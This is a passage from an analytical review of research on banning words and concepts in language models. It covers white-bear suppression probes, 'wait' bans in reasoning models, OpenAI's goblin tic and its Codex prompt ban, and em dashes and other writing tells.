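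The indirect ban was meant to deal with this problem by telling the model not to mention or allude to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". Averaged over all tokens at layer 1, the probe scored 0.66 for this ban, compared with 0.79 for the direct ban and 0.16 for no instruction. The probe therefore does not depend on the concept's name, but a description of a polar bear is still in the prompt, so the result does not show that the model keeps the concept active while it writes. In Mistral 7B, another of the tested models, the indirect ban had its largest effect at layer 0, where only the individual words of the description could have produced it.

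The ban on something unrelated could have shown whether any ban raises the score, but the tables don't include probe scores for it. A neutral sentence about white bears would also have helped separate the effect of banning them from the effect of mentioning them.

A more direct approach is to measure activations while the model writes about something else. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude models copied an unrelated sentence after being told either to think or not to think about a word such as "aquariums". The measurements came from the tokens of the copied sentence, which did not contain the word. The concept was stronger under "think", but in most models it stayed above the level for unrelated words even under "don't think". In Claude Opus 4.1 it faded to that level by the last layer, so it had effectively no influence on the output.

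Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern using a different method, which finds the activity that makes each word more likely to appear later. A concept that Claude was told not to think about was less active than one it was told to think about, but much more active than one the prompt never mentioned. The word "damn" often became active along with the forbidden concept. Together, these experiments are better evidence than the probes are that a banned concept can persist while a model writes. They don't show that the prohibition keeps the concept active, because merely mentioning it might have the same effect.

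### Whether the concept still affects the text

Ramnauth and Scassellati also counted how many of the finished texts named the concept and measured how similar each text was to it. The table uses the arctic prompt as an example, but its figures are averages over all concepts.

| Added instruction | Texts naming the concept | Similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Include white bear in the description | 48.3% | 0.395 |
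| Do not mention white bear | 0% | 0.284 |
| Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions | 0% | 0.282 |
| Do not mention flowers | 12.3% | 0.299 |

The drop from 48.3% to zero exaggerates the ban's effect, because the 48.3% comes from prompts that asked for the concept. Without any instruction, only 10.0% of texts named it. The zero is also doubtful, because when analysing the bans, Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded texts that named the concept. They analysed 408 texts in each of the other conditions, but 375 for the direct ban and 380 for the indirect one. If the missing texts all broke the ban, the true rates were about 8% and 7%, only slightly below the 10.0% without any instruction.

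In matched comparisons, texts written under the direct ban were more similar to the concept than texts written with no instruction, by 0.012. This is a small effect (d = 0.23, where d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences). Asking for the concept raised similarity by 0.120, ten times as much.

This kind of similarity does not necessarily mean that the ban failed. Under a ban on mentioning self-harm, the texts often discussed crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care instead, which may be what the developer wanted.

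A bigger problem is that texts written under an unrelated ban, "Do not mention flowers", were closer to white bears than texts written under "Do not mention white bear". The matched difference was 0.0115, about as large as the effect Ramnauth and Scassellati emphasise. On these figures, adding any ban moves the text slightly towards the concept, and naming the concept in the ban reverses part of that shift. The initial shift may occur because a ban changes the style or length of the answer.

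The exclusions weaken this comparison. Texts that named the concept stayed in the averages for the unrelated ban and for no instruction. These texts are probably more similar to the concept, so removing them would lower both averages. That might increase the direct ban's effect relative to no instruction and even put its average above the unrelated ban's. The published figures therefore don't establish whether banning a concept makes the text more similar to it.

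### The comparison with human thought suppression

The white bear comes from a 1987 paper by Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*. They asked students not to think of a white bear for five minutes and to ring a bell whenever they did, which happened more than once a minute. When the students were then told to think about the bear, they did so more often than students who had been told to think about it from the start.

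The second result is better established in people. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, combined 31 studies and found that the thought reliably rebounded after people stopped suppressing it. People who were still suppressing the thought had it more often than people concentrating on it, but only when something else, such as a second task, took up their attention. Ramnauth and Scassellati never lifted the ban, so they did not test for a rebound. They also banned mentioning a concept rather than thinking about it, and a model can obey such a ban perfectly while representing the concept throughout.

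Ramnauth and Scassellati did not consistently find that a banned concept was more prominent than a requested one, as it should be if bans worked on models as they do on distracted people. Overall attention to the concept's tokens, meaning the weight a model gives them as it processes each later token, was about 1.0% under the ban and 1.2% under the request, although they had predicted that a ban would increase it. A comparison with the unrelated ban found no clear difference, but it had only seven pairs. Some individual attention heads, the components that assign these weights, gave the concept more weight under the ban, but the two prompts put the name in different places, which could also affect particular heads.

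*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the human studies by adding distracting text after "do not mention" and a forbidden word. It reports a rebound in most of nine open models, although gpt-oss-20b showed little or none. The main measure compares the word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after the longest distracting texts. A model may be more likely to repeat any word it has just read, so the result could reflect how recently the word appeared. The measure also uses the heaviest distraction as its baseline, although the human theory predicts the strongest effect under that condition.

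A simpler test is to ask the same question with and without the ban and compare the word's probability. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, using 2,500 questions that called for one-word answers. Sampled answers broke the ban 5% of the time when the word's probability without the ban was below 0.2, and 44% when it was at least 0.8. The test is hard because a one-word answer leaves no room for a paraphrase.

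Banning a word by name raised its probability on about one question in six. This happened in 27% of failures, where the model's most likely answer broke the ban, and in 13% of successes, where that answer obeyed it. In another 40% of failures, the ban clearly lowered the word's probability but not by enough, and in the remaining 33% it had almost no effect. Attention again explained little, since the model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

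## Banning "wait" and similar words from a model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps before it answers, and it often marks second thoughts with "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively". Developers might ban these words to save time and money, because much of this text is repeated checking. Unlike a model limited to one-word answers, a reasoning model has thousands of words in which to find a substitute for a banned one. The question is whether a model that can't write "wait" also stops checking its work.

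*From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports a search of DeepSeek-R1's output for 17 words and phrases that signal reconsideration, in which "wait" made up about 97% of the matches. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that a model usually uses "wait" to extend or reconsider its reasoning before the probability of its answer jumps, and to re-check a result it already has after the jump. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found more words that signal reconsideration in wrong answers than in right ones, but harder problems could cause both the errors and the extra checking.

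A model can reason well without the word "wait". In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 18 runs of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The models almost never wrote "wait" before this training. Their accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of the runs the models still almost never wrote it. "Hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" didn't appear in its place. Models mostly pick up "wait" from training data that contains written-out reasoning.

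Models can also stop using "wait" without a ban. Kou and colleagues trained a small model on 512 solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait," and then applied reinforcement learning. The model's use of the word fell from 7.5 times per thousand tokens to none in three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The team counted words, so the result doesn't show whether the model also checked its work less.

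In another test, models continued partial solutions, some of which contained planted arithmetic errors. After reinforcement learning, the open model OLMo-3 wrote "wait" within two sentences for 73.7% of the solutions with an error and 25.4% of those without one. A ban on the word would therefore affect useful checks as well as pointless ones.

### NoWait

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, introduced a decoding ban called NoWait. To choose the words, they ran Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B 32 times on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and picked out frequent words. The published list has 17:

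For each model, the software then searches the vocabulary for every token that contains one of these words, which catches variants such as "Wait" and "WAIT". It also catches "Ohio", which contains "oh", so the researchers removed unreasonable matches by hand. Without this step, the software would also suppress "know", which contains "now", and "many", which contains "any". During decoding, the software gives every token left on the list a large negative logit.

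The table shows accuracy before and after the ban, with the change in output length in brackets. AMC 2023 is an easier competition than the AIME.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3% → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (−28%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (−14%) |

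The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a two-point difference over five runs is just three answers out of 150. Accuracy on these tests was roughly unchanged, while the text became much shorter. The ban reduced accuracy more on some questions about images. On one such test, Kimi-VL's output shrank by 60% and its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%.

Wang and colleagues say that NoWait does not stop a model from reflecting. In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B derived essentially the same algebra five times without the ban, but with it discarded a false root and checked its solution once against both original equations. In another, a model answered a question about the energy of a pendulum in a video, and the ban cut its reasoning from 2,119 tokens to 445. In the parts printed in the paper, the model describes the video and then answers without discussing energy. The ban may have removed some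 of the thinking there along with the hesitation, but two selected examples can't show how often the ban preserves reflection or removes it.

The method worked less well on Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. These are distilled models, which learn from text written by a stronger model. Their accuracy fell by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend on the reflection words to structure their reasoning. But the comparison model, Qwen3-32B, was also much larger, so size could explain the difference.

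### Blocking "wait" only when it is unlikely

In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove only the checks that merely confirm what the model has already written, which they call self-affirmation reflections. The first word of such a check tends to have a lower probability than that of other checks, so they block "wait" only when its probability is below a threshold.

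One of their examples shows when banning "wait" leads a model to use other words instead. A model is working out how many ways three maths books and five English books can stand on a shelf if each subject stays together. The researchers stopped it at two points and generated four continuations from each. At the first point all four checked the work, two of them without "wait", starting with "Let me double-check" and "Just to make sure". At the second point one continuation began with "Wait", and the other three went straight to a total of 4,320. Banning "wait" at the first point would leave most of the checking in place, because other likely openings also lead to a check. Banning it at the second point would make the model more likely to go straight to its answer.

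The answer 4,320 is wrong. The two blocks of books can stand in two orders, so the correct total is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440. Yet Liu and colleagues present the second check as unnecessary. A low probability for "wait" means the model is likely to move on, which is a poor reason to skip a check if the model is mistaken.

With the best threshold for each model, the method shortened output by 8 to 19% across five models and changed average accuracy by less than one point. One of the five was a distilled model with 32 billion parameters, the same size as QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. When the software blocked every "wait" with a probability below 0.9, the distilled model lost 4.1 points on AIME 2024 and the other two lost 1.6 each. This agrees with the conclusion about distilled models, but with 240 answers per model, the difference could be due to chance.

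The researchers say that other likely tokens can still start necessary checks when "wait" is blocked. They give examples, such as the bookshelf one, but don't count the substitutes. Wider bans give some indirect evidence. For the smallest model, a threshold of 0.9 cut output by 19% when applied to "wait" alone, 27% when "alternatively" was added, and 44% when "but" was added as well. The further drop from adding "but" would make sense if "but" had been introducing some of the checks that "wait" no longer could. However, "but" also introduced checks before "wait" was banned, so the figures don't show how many checks moved from one word to the other.

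*From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) reports that, inside these models, words that mark a turn, such as "but" and "however", gain probability in the later middle layers, while "wait" becomes likely only in the last layers. A decoding ban acts on the final scores, after the model has already shifted towards a change of direction, so "but" is a natural substitute for "wait".

### A wider ban on two small models

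Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested whether models keep checking their work under a ban. They used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and banned 31 words, including "wait", "hmm", "oops", "maybe" and "again", as well as "I", "we", "let" and "using". One version of the ban listed the words in the prompt and told the model to use only formal, objective language. The other masked the token that would complete each word.

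The four tests were BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from academic subjects), AIME 2024, and GSM8K (school arithmetic). Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, then the percentage solved at least once in sixteen attempts.

| Model and test | No ban | Prompt ban | Token ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 / 64.5 | 33.1 / 81.3 | 28.5 / 64.2 |
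| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7 / 37.8 | 9.4 / 43.4 | 8.9 / 38.8 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1 / 35.3 | 6.7 / 40.0 | 10.1 / 36.3 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6 / 95.9 | 78.2 / 96.0 | 75.6 / 95.1 |
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 / 90.9 | 61.6 / 91.1 | 66.0 / 91.5 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7 / 70.1 | 32.7 / 70.2 | 41.5 / 72.0 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6 / 48.1 | 23.3 / 46.7 | 23.4 / 58.8 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2 / 97.3 | 87.7 / 98.0 | 89.5 / 98.3 |

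The most striking gain was on AIME 2024, where banning the tokens raised the 7B model's score over sixteen attempts from 48.1% to 58.8%. Yu and colleagues take such gains as evidence that reasoning ability doesn't depend on these tokens.

A simpler explanation is the limit on output length. Yu and colleagues cut every answer off at 4,096 tokens. When Liu and colleagues allowed the same 7B model 32,000 tokens, it averaged about 13,800 per AIME 2024 problem and solved 50.8% of the problems in one attempt, compared with 21.6% in Yu and colleagues' study. Many answers in that study must have been cut off, so a ban that shortened the reasoning could raise the score by letting more of them finish. On GSM8K, where the model needs only about 1,500 tokens, the token ban slightly lowered its score on a single attempt. The 1.5B model doesn't fit this explanation as well, since its AIME score on one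 attempt fell under both bans.

Scores over sixteen attempts are also hard to interpret on multiple-choice tests. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so sixteen random guesses would include the right answer about 81% of the time. A ban that only made answers more varied could look like it improved reasoning. This doesn't affect AIME, where the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

As a control, Yu and colleagues banned random words and words as frequent as the markers. With one attempt per problem, models scored higher under the marker ban than under the control bans in all 32 comparisons, sometimes by only 0.1 points, so the choice of words seems to matter. But the control lists contained words that a model needs to solve problems, such as "total", "value", "number" and "first", so banning them may itself have lowered scores.

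### Whether the models kept checking

Yu and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to label whether each answer contained reflection before the final answer, after it, both or neither. Recalculating, testing a claim on a concrete case and trying another method counted as reflection, but only expressing confidence or doubt didn't. By this measure, the 7B model still reflected in many of its answers under the token ban. In one arithmetic answer under the ban, a model wrote "there must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and corrected its total.

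The same answer referred to an earlier result as "the initial answer given by the assistant", probably because the ban covered "I". It also introduced the correction with "But", which wasn't on the banned list. The list also left out "however", "check" and "verify", and NoWait blocks all four words. Much of what Yu and colleagues call marker-free reflection may therefore use markers that they didn't ban. Switching to one of those markers is still substitution, but it is easier than checking without any signal word.

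*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that a model can act on its uncertainty only after expressing it in the text, and that "wait" is one of many ways to do so. Banning the word would then matter only if it kept the model from expressing doubt at all.

The prompt ban sometimes reduced checking. For the 7B model on GSM8K, it removed reflection from many answers, while the token ban removed it from almost none. Single-attempt accuracy fell by 3.5 points with the prompt ban and 1.7 with the token ban, which would make sense if some of the lost checks had been useful. The request for formal language could also have reduced both reflection and accuracy.

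The prompt ban removed the words less reliably. On MMLU-Pro, it raised the count of "wait". This resembles the one-word tests in which naming a forbidden word sometimes made it more likely. But Yu and colleagues counted markers per answer, so longer answers could also explain the increase.

Yu and colleagues' evidence on reflection depends heavily on their judge model. Its instructions classify empty or incomplete answers as "no reflection". If a token ban lets more answers finish within 4,096 tokens, fewer will get that label for being incomplete, and the ban may seem to reduce reflection less than it did. Model judges can also get a trend backwards. When Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3, the rate of genuine revisions rose during training from 1.3% to 15.9%. One model judge's labels showed the rate falling from 26.0% to 12.9%, though a second judge's results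 were close to the experts'. Yu and colleagues report no comparison between their judge's labels and human labels.

### Banning words that do no reasoning

Some effects of a ban may have little to do with the banned words. In *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints*, Jehu-Appiah (2026) expected that banning the verb "to be" would force models to reason more explicitly. A control prompt, which should have made no difference, banned 20 filler words such as "very", "just" and "basically". Six models answered 130 questions in seven categories, including logic, ethics and mathematics.

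| Instruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No added instruction | 83.0% |
| No forms of "to be" | 86.7% |
| Check assumptions and consider alternatives | 87.2% |
| No forms of "to have" | 88.4% |
| No filler words | 89.7% |

The filler-word ban helped most, with a gain of 6.7 points among answers that obeyed the ban and 6.0 points among all answers. Jehu-Appiah suggests that any ban pushes a model away from fluent but shallow habits, and that a trivial ban does so without making sentences harder to write. This explanation came after the results, and the experiment didn't test it.

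The effect of the filler-word ban also varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the ban, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 58.8% to 83.1%. However, the analysis included only 182 of Gemini's trials without an added instruction and 243 with the ban, out of roughly 520 planned for each condition. If we leave Gemini out and weight the other five models equally, the filler-word ban still has the largest average gain, at 5.7 points, but that is only half a point more than the ban on "to have".

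Jehu-Appiah didn't count what replaced the fillers, although the prompt suggested alternatives. In Claude Sonnet 4's answers to ethical dilemmas, hedges fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.63 per hundred words, so the model doesn't seem to have turned to other hedges. The share of answers that criticised at least one option before choosing rose from 40% to 60%. These figures come from automatic pattern matching on 15 answers per condition.

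Yu and colleagues compared a prompt that banned reflection markers with one that banned random words. On BIG-Bench Hard, the 1.5B model's score rose from 28.0% to 33.1% with the first ban and to 32.4% with the second, so most of the gain had nothing to do with reflection. Banning random words made almost no difference to that model's score on MMLU-Pro, and it lowered the 7B model's scores on all four tests. An improvement after a prompt ban is therefore weak evidence that the model had been checking too much.

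## Goblins, em dashes and other writing habits in released chatbots

The experiments so far mostly compared one model with and without a ban. When a company tries to remove a habit between two releases, it usually changes many other things too. A new habit in the later model may therefore be a substitute for the old one or unrelated to it.

### A reward for playful metaphors

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the history of one habit in unusual detail. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

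The creatures became even more frequent with GPT-5.4, and most of them came from Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. In Nerdy's system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, the model was told to be a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

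OpenAI traced the goblin habit to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and a reward signal scores them. It compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with these words higher. Differences between tasks can't explain this result, but answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured playfulness in general, with goblins as a by-product.

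OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs were used for later fine-tuning, and training on them made the model use the word more. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

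A controlled experiment suggests that the reuse of outputs may have mattered a great deal. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models under a single system prompt on answers that always included the word "goblin", then tested them under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3 4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, a persona similar to Nerdy, the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others, so the habit spread much less.

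Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by how close each prompt is to the model's default behaviour. Training under a prompt close to the default changes something the model also uses under other prompts, while training under an unusual persona changes mainly that persona. If the same is true of ChatGPT, rewarding mentions of goblins under the Nerdy persona might not have been enough to spread them so widely. But Zhao and colleagues trained their models on written examples rather than with a reward, so their results are only loosely comparable to OpenAI's case.

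### The ban in Codex and the changes to training

OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt that had encouraged it.

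OpenAI therefore added a ban to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent, where it appears twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*. The ban covers goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other animals or creatures, except where the user's question clearly calls for one. It only hides the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the ban for users who want the creatures back. OpenAI intended the changes to the reward and the data to stop later models from acquiring the habit.

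One commenter on the forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* guessed that the list was so broad in order to keep the model from switching to a similar creature. The six named creatures are exactly the ones OpenAI had identified as tics, so they were part of the original habit rather than substitutes that appeared after a ban on goblins. But the phrase about other creatures does forbid such substitutes.

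OpenAI does not report a substitute appearing after the ban or describe looking for one. It also gives no figures for models after GPT-5.5. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) dates the overuse of goblins to GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.5, which suggests that it has since faded. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on writing habits in general for models available on 1 October 2026 and finds few comparable measurements of the newest ones.

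Which words could substitute for "goblin" depends on what the model was using it for. Gizmodo noticed that GPT-5.5 seemed to use "goblin" where a person might write "thingy". In that case "bug" or "problem" could replace it, and OpenAI would presumably be happy with either. If the purpose was to sound whimsical, the model could call a faulty program a "cursed toaster", which is just as whimsical and doesn't break the ban. Filtering creature words out of the training data wouldn't prevent this, but removing the reward for playfulness might.

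*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tested the ban on a small scale, asking five GPT models each question ten times with the Codex prompt and ten times without it. When asked for a favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times without the prompt and never with it. Its new answers included "gumption" and "galleon", three times each. But the Codex prompt contains much more than the creature ban, so the ban may not explain the change. GPT-5.5 never answered "goblin", even without the prompt, and its most common answer still changed from "garden" to "gumption" when the prompt was added.

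The same post shows that a test can easily miss a habit. OpenAI employees had noticed GPT-5.5's goblins as soon as they tried it in Codex, but the model produced none when asked for a favourite word, a creature starting with "g", or topics for a conversation about fantasy. A model that puts goblins into its metaphors won't necessarily name one when asked for a word. The author took the results as evidence that the habit did not come from training on human feedback, then added a link to an account in which OpenAI attributed it to a training reward.

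Zhao and colleagues tested another remedy, which confines a habit to one prompt. Their method adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

L = L_task + E_x[KL(f₀(· | default, x) ‖ f_θ(· | default, x))]

Here f₀ is the original model, f_θ is the model in training, and x is a user's question. The KL term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the probabilities of the model in training under its default prompt move away from the original model's. With this penalty, Qwen3 4B still mentioned goblins in 61.0% of answers under the training prompt, but the rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%. Unlike a ban on particular words, the penalty applies to the probabilities of all words, so it would discourage gremlins or cursed toasters under the default prompt as well as goblins.

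### Em dashes and what replaces them

The em dash, the long dash that sets off an aside or a break in a sentence, may be chatbots' best-known writing habit. The habit was partly deliberate. In *Dash It All! Is AI Em Dash Addiction Real?* (Chambers), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company added more em dashes because users liked them, and later thought there were too many.

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. Two of Meta's Llama models used no em dashes, while GPT-4.1 used the most, at 10.62 per thousand words. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 per thousand words but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so whether a model overuses em dashes depends heavily on the human writer used for comparison.

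Freeburg then gave four of the models two instructions. The first banned markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text, and the second banned both markdown and em dashes. The table shows em dashes per thousand words.

| Model | No restriction | No markdown | No markdown or em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 |
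| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 |

GPT-4.1 kept about a third of its em dashes even when the prompt banned them by name, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped nearly all of its em dashes when the prompt mentioned only formatting. Freeburg argues that the em dash is a remnant of markdown that survives a ban on formatting because it is also ordinary punctuation. This explanation fits GPT-4.1 but not Opus. Freeburg attributes such differences to each company's fine-tuning, which makes the theory compatible with almost any result, and concedes that it is hard to test.

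The table also doesn't show what Opus wrote in place of the em dashes. Opus may have used commas or full stops, restructured its sentences, or switched to another dash. Freeburg reports checking for other kinds of dash only in Llama's essays, and found none.

A model could switch to another dash when em dashes are suppressed. Chambers counted dashes in short paragraphs by 27 models. In five paragraphs of about 100 words each, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote no em dashes but used five en dashes, which are slightly shorter. This rate of roughly ten per thousand words is close to the rate at which Opus 4.6 used em dashes in Freeburg's essays. A count of em dashes alone would have missed Opus 4.1's dash habit. Chambers doesn't know whether Anthropic intended this, and there is no evidence that anyone had suppressed em dashes in that model.

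In another small test, *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from*, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick also used en dashes and no em dashes. The blogger who ran it had switched from em dashes to en dashes to look less like a chatbot, but decided this was useless, reasoning that readers who can tell the two apart will judge the content and style instead.

These counts are small and depend on the task. Chambers found that Claude Sonnet 4 also favoured en dashes, while Freeburg counted 8.29 em dashes per thousand words in that model's essays. There is clearer evidence that OpenAI's later models use fewer dashes. In Freeburg's main test, GPT-5.4 used em dashes at about an eighth of GPT-4.1's rate. In the blogger's test, GPT-5.5 used dashes of all kinds at about 40% of GPT-4.1's rate.

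### Thousands of other patterns

In September 2026, the digital marketing agency Graphite, where Druck is chief AI officer, published a much larger comparison. It used 10,000 articles by human writers and 90,000 by nine models on the same topics, and anyone can download the data. Druck calls a word, short phrase or sentence pattern a tell if a model uses it at least twice as often as people do and it is common enough to measure (Franzen, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*).

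OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than the human writers do, and a set of well-known signs of chatbot writing, or tells, 29% less often. But Druck found about 3,700 tells in its articles, slightly more than in those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45% of the tells found across the two models appear in both. Druck concludes that tells change between versions but don't go away.

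The 45% overlap makes the turnover sound larger than it is, because it is a share of the two lists combined. If each model has about 3,700 tells, they have roughly 2,300 in common, so about six in ten of Astra's tells were already in Sol's writing. Some of the others may count as new only because of the cut-off. For example, a phrase that Sol used 1.9 times as often as people and Astra used 2.1 times as often would count as new, although its use barely changed.

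Some of the new tells also seem unlikely to be substitutes for the old ones. Sol uses "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra uses "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. The two phrases have different functions, so neither can replace the other.

A better candidate is Astra's habit of explaining what things are not. It uses "rather than", "not simply" and similar phrases 12 times as often as human writers. If OpenAI had trained Astra to avoid "It's not X, it's Y", then "Y rather than X" would be an obvious substitute. Gizmodo found a ban on platitudes of the form "I will do X, not Y" in the Codex prompt for GPT-5.5, which suggests that OpenAI dislikes such contrasts. But that prompt was for a different model, and it doesn't show how OpenAI trained Astra.

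Graphite later added Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to the comparison. According to Franzen, em dashes fell from 2.92 per thousand words in Opus 5 to 0.015 in Opus 5.5, a drop of about 99%. The number of tells fell only from 2,666 to 2,548. The measured gap between the model's overall word choice and that of human writers shrank by 19%, from 0.064 to 0.052. Astra's gap was larger than Sol's, at 0.109 compared with 0.101.

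The small drop in the number of tells is very weak evidence about whether something replaced the em dash. The em dash is one habit among thousands, so removing it barely changes the total with or without a substitute. The total also doesn't measure how strong each habit is, so a model could use every tell half as often and most of them would still be counted.

Researchers could find out what replaced the em dash by counting the other marks that set off asides in Graphite's articles. If Opus 5.5 writes as many asides as Opus 5, the combined count of commas, brackets, colons and en dashes should have risen by about three per thousand words. If it hasn't, the model is probably building its sentences differently. The original count would have missed en dashes, because Druck describes the em dash as either the long character or a double hyphen.

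Among the phrases that changed in Opus 5.5, "is especially helpful" may have replaced "is genuinely". Opus 5.5 writes "is genuinely" one twenty-sixth as often as Opus 5 did, and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often. A writer recommending a product could use either phrase for emphasis. Because both models wrote about the same topics, someone could check whether "is especially helpful" appears in the articles and positions where Opus 5 wrote "is genuinely". If it mostly appears elsewhere, the two changes are probably unrelated.

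Even a good match wouldn't show that suppression caused the change. A new model may have different training data, rewards and intended personality, any of which can bring in new phrases. Druck told Franzen that AI companies probably target well-known tells, but called this a guess. Graphite's analysis doesn't identify the causes either. The earlier comparison of Gemma before and after training against overused phrases is better evidence because the researchers knew what they had changed.

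Franzen also reports that the combined strength of 11 familiar tells fell by 53% between Opus 4 and Opus 5.5, while the total number of tells fell by only 32%, from 3,746 to 2,548. The familiar tells could have fallen further even if Anthropic didn't target them, because they became well known through older models' heavy overuse. The most noticeable habits of old models tend to weaken in new ones, just as last year's most popular baby names tend to lose ground.

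Frequency also doesn't show whether a phrase is out of place. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that is only weakly connected to what the text needs to communicate. They recommend reporting both how many responses contain a pattern and how many contain it without good reason. "Rather than" is sometimes the clearest way to prevent a misunderstanding, so some uses may be justified even if a model uses it 12 times as often as people do.

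### "Not X but Y"

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) studies epanorthosis, a figure of speech in which a speaker rejects one description to replace it with a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation". In a small English test, three Claude models used it about twice as often as people in speeches, but only about a sixth as often in informal answers to questions. Neither difference would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. Classical orators used the figure and people still do, so Boggia aims to match the human rate in each genre rather than eliminate it.

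Boggia then had the three models write 72 Italian texts. Half of the prompts included an extra one-line instruction to write affirmatively and avoid phrases that negate one thing to introduce a better one. The table shows how often these phrases appeared per ten thousand words.

| Genre | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% |
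| Argument | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% |
| Promotional writing | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% |

The reductions for speeches and argument are statistically significant, but the one for promotional writing could easily be due to chance. As Boggia notes, the instruction brought the models close to the human rate, about 14 per ten thousand words for Italian speeches and 12 for argument, but only on average. The two larger models, Sonnet and Opus, stopped using the figure, while the smallest, Haiku, cut its use by about half. If the three wrote similar amounts, Haiku still used it about 33 times per ten thousand words in speeches, so none of the three was close to the human rate.

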